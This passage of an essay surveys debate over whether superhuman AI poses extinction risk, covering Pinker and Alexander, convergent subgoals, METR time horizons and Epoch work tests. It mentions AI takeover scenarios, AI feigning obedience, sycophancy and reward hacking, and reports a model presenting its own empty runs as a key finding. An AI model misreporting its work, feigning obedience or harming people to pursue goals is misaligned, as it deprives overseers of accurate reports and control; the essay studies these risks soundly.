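AI might also be safe without resembling us. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky's book and argues that AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He proposes that developers shape an AI's motives and restrict its options well enough that they can use its work to make the next generation safer.

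Taken literally, Dynomight's premise that nobody knows what an AI with an IQ of 300 would be like is too strong. The commenter Aunche thought that humans could prepare for aliens if they had a blueprint of the aliens' biology, or of a related species with an IQ of 50, but that nothing equivalent exists for AI. Today's models seem to me a fair equivalent, since researchers can study them at length before anything much more intelligent arrives. But a far more capable AI might not keep their human-like traits. Those traits wouldn't guarantee safety anyway, since humans of ordinary intelligence have done terrible things with power.

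### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human ambition onto machines. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his complaint that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that despots are a product of natural selection in one species of primate. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints a passage in which he calls it a fallacy to think that intelligence implies a will to power, since the two traits merely happen to occur together in humans.

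Pinker's objection is hard to combine with the hope that AI will resemble us. Someone who expects AI to absorb human kindness from our writing has some reason to expect it to absorb human ambition too. The objection is strongest if AI minds are very unlike ours.

Pinker returned to the dispute on 23 November, seven weeks after Alexander's letter, with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It begins with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. A superintelligent AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker offers this as an example of the doomsday stories he is sceptical of. But the AI kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment", which doesn't require an alpha male's love of power. The story illustrates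 the argument from convergent subgoals, which requires only an AI with a large project and people in its way.

Pinker's claim about ambition also fits Dynomight's argument. If intelligence doesn't imply any particular desire, as the orthogonality thesis also holds, then knowing that the aliens have an IQ of 300 tells us very little about what they want. They may have a great interest in power, or none. To reassure us, Pinker needs another reason to expect harmless goals, and he gives one in the ArtsJournal passage. He says that a system that pursued paperclips while oblivious to everything else would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent it and put it in charge. That may be true if the society knows what it is building. According to Robbins's satirical verdict on the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Alexander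 believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended.

A better defence of Pinker's conclusion is to ask how often an AI's subgoals would lead it to attack people. Grace says that she wants some good romance and that controlling the universe would help, but it would take so many resources and so much effort that she spends very little time on it. An AI might find it easier, but she doesn't know whether it would be easy enough to turn a laughable plan into the obvious best move. She imagines superintelligent systems that try to increase Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. They persuade everybody to buy far too much, but never find that murdering all humans is the best strategy. An AI that cared only about the near future would have even less reason to seize control.

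Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, whose title uses another name for the idea of convergent subgoals. Arepo suspects that the idea has been defined too vaguely to yield real predictions, and places it in a class of armchair predictions that have rarely come true. Arepo admits to not being an expert, but the complaint seems reasonable. We can know that resources help with almost any goal without knowing how hard a particular AI would try to get them, or what it would do to people along the way. These doubts are a more serious problem for anyone who thinks doom is likely than for Dynomight.

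### What is left of the comparison

Only the objections that AI will obey us or resemble us could defeat the comparison with aliens. If we were sure that superhuman AI would always follow instructions, or would share our values closely enough, we would know something about it that we don't know about the aliens, and it would make sense to worry mainly about its owners. At present we have some evidence for both, which makes AI less mysterious than the aliens, but not enough to be sure of either or to know that things will definitely be fine.

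The other objections reduce the estimated danger by varying amounts. Doubts about the power of intelligence make the thirty aliens less frightening, but those doubts apply less well to AI that can run quickly and in many copies. An off switch helps as long as people can see what an AI is doing and can stop it without losing too much. Pinker's argument about ambition removes one reason to expect a takeover, and Grace's doubts about subgoals weaken another. The complaint about science fiction justifies distrusting a strong reaction to the story, but it doesn't weaken the premises.

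Pinker and Alexander disagree mostly about how large the danger is. Pinker says Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". According to Robbins, both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

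## Will such AI arrive, and what follows if it might?

Pinker and Alexander argue about the size of the danger, but Dynomight suspects that most disagreements about AI risk are about whether AI with an IQ of 300 could arrive at all. In a passage that the commenter Ajedi32 quoted on Frontpage, Dynomight conjectures that people who truly accept that such AI may appear "are almost always at least somewhat worried about AI-risk", and that people who aren't worried almost never truly accept it. If so, someone who wants to change a sceptic's mind should talk about how fast AI is improving rather than about paperclip scenarios.

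### Three invented readers

The commenter qsort multiplies the chance that such AI arrives by the chance of disaster if it does. Suppose three readers give these answers about the next thirty years (the numbers are invented).

| Reader | Chance that the AI arrives | Chance of disaster if it does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Cara | 90% | 0.2% | 0.18% |

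Ana thinks the risk is ninety times as large as Ben does, although they agree completely about what would happen if the AI arrived. Ben's estimate is low because he doubts it will arrive. Cara's is almost the same, but she expects the AI to arrive and doubts it would be dangerous. News of a big jump in AI abilities should therefore alarm Ben but not Cara, who was expecting it. Dynomight's conjecture is, in effect, that nearly everyone who isn't worried shares Ben's doubt that such AI will arrive.

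Several commenters on Frontpage took Ben's position. One of them, baggachipz, called current AI "a fancy guessing algorithm" and thought this made the whole argument moot. NoahZuniga replied by asking whether there wasn't at least a 1 percent chance of AI that smart within thirty years. Ajedi32 thought the conjecture was correct, and said many people doubt that today's language models will ever become an agent with wants and long-term plans.

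Caras are harder to find. Aunche accepted that the aliens and the AI were about equally risky, but concluded that nobody should take either seriously, mainly because nobody can prepare for them. That is a reason not to worry about the AI, rather than a belief that it would be safe. Another commenter, gregates, said that anyone who has watched *Star Trek* can see the risk, and that people really disagree about what to do. But reducesuffering pointed out that the thread was full of people who refused to accept any risk.

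The word "truly" makes the conjecture hard to test. If someone says such AI may well come but isn't worried, a defender can always reply that they haven't truly accepted it. A fair test needs a sign of acceptance other than worry, such as a forecast or a bet.

Dynomight's definition of the AI also helps the conjecture. It says the AI has goals, so anyone who expects brilliant machines without goals counts as doubting that such AI will arrive. Timothy Gowers (2026), a mathematician, recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that this was roughly his position in January 2025. He thought an AI would need to want things before it could want to kill us all, and he wasn't convinced that it would want anything. Gowers seems to have doubted that AI would be dangerous, as Cara does, but Dynomight's definition puts him with Ben.

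Gowers also admits that he had resisted thinking about the subject because he feared discovering moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He compares this with his refusal to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. Other people may reject the idea that such AI will arrive for the same reason. In that case, the people who accept the idea would also tend to be the ones who worry, as Dynomight expects, but better evidence about whether such AI will arrive wouldn't change many minds.

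### People who expect powerful AI and don't fear doom

The best candidates for Cara are Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) replies to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The founders don't say when they expect superhuman AI, but they expect AI agents to move along a continuum from powerless to able to take over the world. They put Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it off but it couldn't conquer the world. They think AI systems will go through a similar stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others.

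Barnett and colleagues are calm about this because they expect people to use the intermediate stage to find problems and fix them. They say that OpenAI made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and patching it, without anyone discovering a "solution" to alignment. They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can only change the genome, which holds very little of what a brain ends up containing, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like raising a child in a culture where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, since the child will very probably come to believe that too.

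Part of the essay also applies to Dynomight's premise about ignorance. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could have many motives, including a plot to poison everyone. Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody should take the plot seriously without specific evidence, and that the same goes for the idea that AI systems that seem friendly are secretly hostile.

This is a good reason not to assume that today's chatbots are plotting, but it is less reassuring about an AI with an IQ of 300. We trust the coworker because we have a lot of experience with coworkers and their cookies, while all our experience with AI is of systems much weaker than the one Dynomight describes. The plan to fix problems as they appear also works only if the problems are visible while the AI is still weak enough to correct. And it may not help much if AI turns out to have human motives, as the essay suggests.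 One reader answered that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because they would have preferences other people don't share.

Whether the essay counts against the conjecture depends on what "somewhat worried" means. Barnett and colleagues argue against the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. They call the existing problems of sycophancy (AI telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (AI getting a good score without doing the intended task) "certainly concerning". Barnett also accepted in the earlier LessWrong dispute that advanced AI could be dangerous. But if concern about sycophancy and reward hacking is enough, almost everybody is worried about AI and the conjecture is close to trivial. On a stricter reading, these three are exceptions to it, though Dynomight's "almost always" allows for some.

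A survey could test the conjecture better than a few examples. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes one from 2024, in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Seventy-two percent thought AI safety research should have a higher priority. Alexander guesses the numbers would be higher today.

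The product of two probabilities can't be larger than either of them. So a researcher who gives a 10 percent chance to disaster from superhuman AI must give at least 10 percent to its arrival, and at least 10 percent to disaster if it arrives. Over half of the researchers therefore seem closer to Ana than to Ben or Cara. To test Dynomight's conjecture, someone would need to know whether the others doubted the arrival or the disaster, which these results don't show.

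### Evidence on arrival

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of progress. This measure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Most of the tasks are in software. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

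The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 27-hour horizon into about 12 or 62 hours.

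Some forecasters now expect superhuman AI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that 2027 will probably bring an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Even the AI in the second forecast might fall short of an IQ of 300, but it is close to what Dynomight has in mind.

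Their main evidence is a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The speed-up surprised Lifland and colleagues. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model gave under a 4 percent chance of one this large by November. They may be right to change their minds so quickly, but after such a big surprise they could easily be surprised again, in either direction.

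AI looks less impressive when it does somebody's actual job. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average in October. They stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch would reject or revise every piece if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

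Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

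Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks extrapolations from METR's chart badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. One extrapolation predicts that in September 2026 the horizon, the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, will be 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data. Naam also discusses possible replies, including that some of the tasks OpenAI's researchers give AI may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead.

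Neither METR nor Epoch measures anything like an IQ of 300. METR rates a task by how long it takes skilled people, so its scale covers work that people can do. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would go from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, and to a working lifetime of 80,000 hours in about three and a half years. An AI with that horizon would succeed half the time at work that takes a programmer a whole career. That would be extraordinary, but the AI might still never have an idea beyond a human programmer. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

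Epoch's scale has an even lower ceiling, because a perfect score only means the AI is as good as an Epoch employee. A low score doesn't rule out great intelligence either. Someone brilliant at mathematics could still draw the kind of cluttered chart that Claude Fable 5.1 produced for Epoch.

The disagreement between Naam and the AI Futures Project matters less to Dynomight's argument than it seems to, because it is mostly about the next few years and Dynomight's premise is about the next few decades. Even if Naam is right that the forecasts for 2027 are wildly wrong, that gives little reason to rule out such AI arriving by 2045.

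A commenter on *the basic argument for ai safety*, a short post that gives superintelligence at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years, challenges the idea more directly. The commenter thinks we should start by assuming that superintelligence won't arrive soon, because it could arrive in any of a great many decades, so each has only a very small chance. That would be sensible if we knew nothing about the present decade. But we know that companies are spending heavily to build such AI and that their models have improved very quickly on at least some kinds of difficult work, so Ben's estimate of 1 percent over thirty years now looks much too low.

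### From worry to action

Dynomight conceded to Ethan Heilman on Lemmy that accepting that such AI may arrive doesn't settle what to do about it. Dynomight supports significant spending, but that position goes beyond the minimal argument. Heilman had also asked which other dangers AI might help reduce. A policy that delays AI would delay that help too.

Ajedi32 asked on Frontpage how anyone could prepare for something that may never arrive and might be dangerous only "in unspecified abstract ways". Benthall (2026) makes a similar complaint in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. The exposure is enormous, since it includes everyone who would otherwise live between now and the end of the Sun. But the hazard is just "AI", which he considers far too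 vague a term for a discussion of human extinction.

Some precautions work against a vague danger. A government can store food without knowing whether a war, a drought or a flood will cause the next shortage. Similarly, people can study AI models, monitor what they do and keep the ability to halt development without knowing exactly how a disaster would happen. Ajedi32 thought that much of this was happening anyway, because AI that serves human interests is big business. That incentive should lead companies to fix faults that customers notice, but not necessarily an AI that only pretends to be obedient, since it would sell just as well.

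Preparing for AI should also be easier than preparing for aliens. The only preparation Aunche could think of for the aliens was deciding to kill them on sight, and even that would be difficult because they could land anywhere. Nobody can stop the alien ship from coming, but AI with an IQ of 300 will arrive only if people build it, so governments and companies can reduce both the chance that it arrives and the chance of disaster if it does. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

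Measures like these compete with other uses of money and attention. In the Frontpage thread, softwaredoug proposed that people should be 5 percent worried about AI safety and 95 percent about climate change, which breaks temperature records every year and could drive millions of people from their homes. NoahZuniga calculated that, by that split, if the world should spend $300 billion on climate change, it should spend about $15 billion on AI risk. ACCount37 wanted the proportions reversed, because climate change could cause much death and suffering but isn't an extinction risk.

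softwaredoug and ACCount37 mostly disagreed about what sort of AI to expect. To explain the 5 percent, softwaredoug gave the examples of a badly programmed medical machine and an AI agent with too many permissions. ACCount37 was imagining an AI that plays human politics and always wins. Dynomight's conjecture fits this dispute quite well. But even if they had agreed about the AI, the size of the risk wouldn't settle how much to spend on it. That depends on what the next billion dollars would achieve, which is much harder to predict for AI risk than for wind turbines.

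Gowers used to worry more about climate change than about AI. In 2026 he joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman founded after winning a Fields Medal and announcing that he would give up mathematical research. Gowers is less concerned than Tsimerman. He says he joined because he doesn't know how worried he should be, and the stakes are so high that he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He now regards his old objections as "layer-1 arguments", which occur to people when they first hear about the subject and already have well-known replies. He thinks a sceptic needs an answer to those replies, though he doesn't claim they are decisive.

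Gowers reports a simple calculation of the institute's possible benefit. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, meaning 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. If they instead removed a thousandth of a 10 percent risk, the expected number would be about 800,000, which is still a lot of people for the price of an institute. But nobody knows whether mathematicians can achieve either reduction, and almost any project would look worthwhile if its supporters could assume it would slightly reduce the risk of human extinction. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more, especially in the short term.
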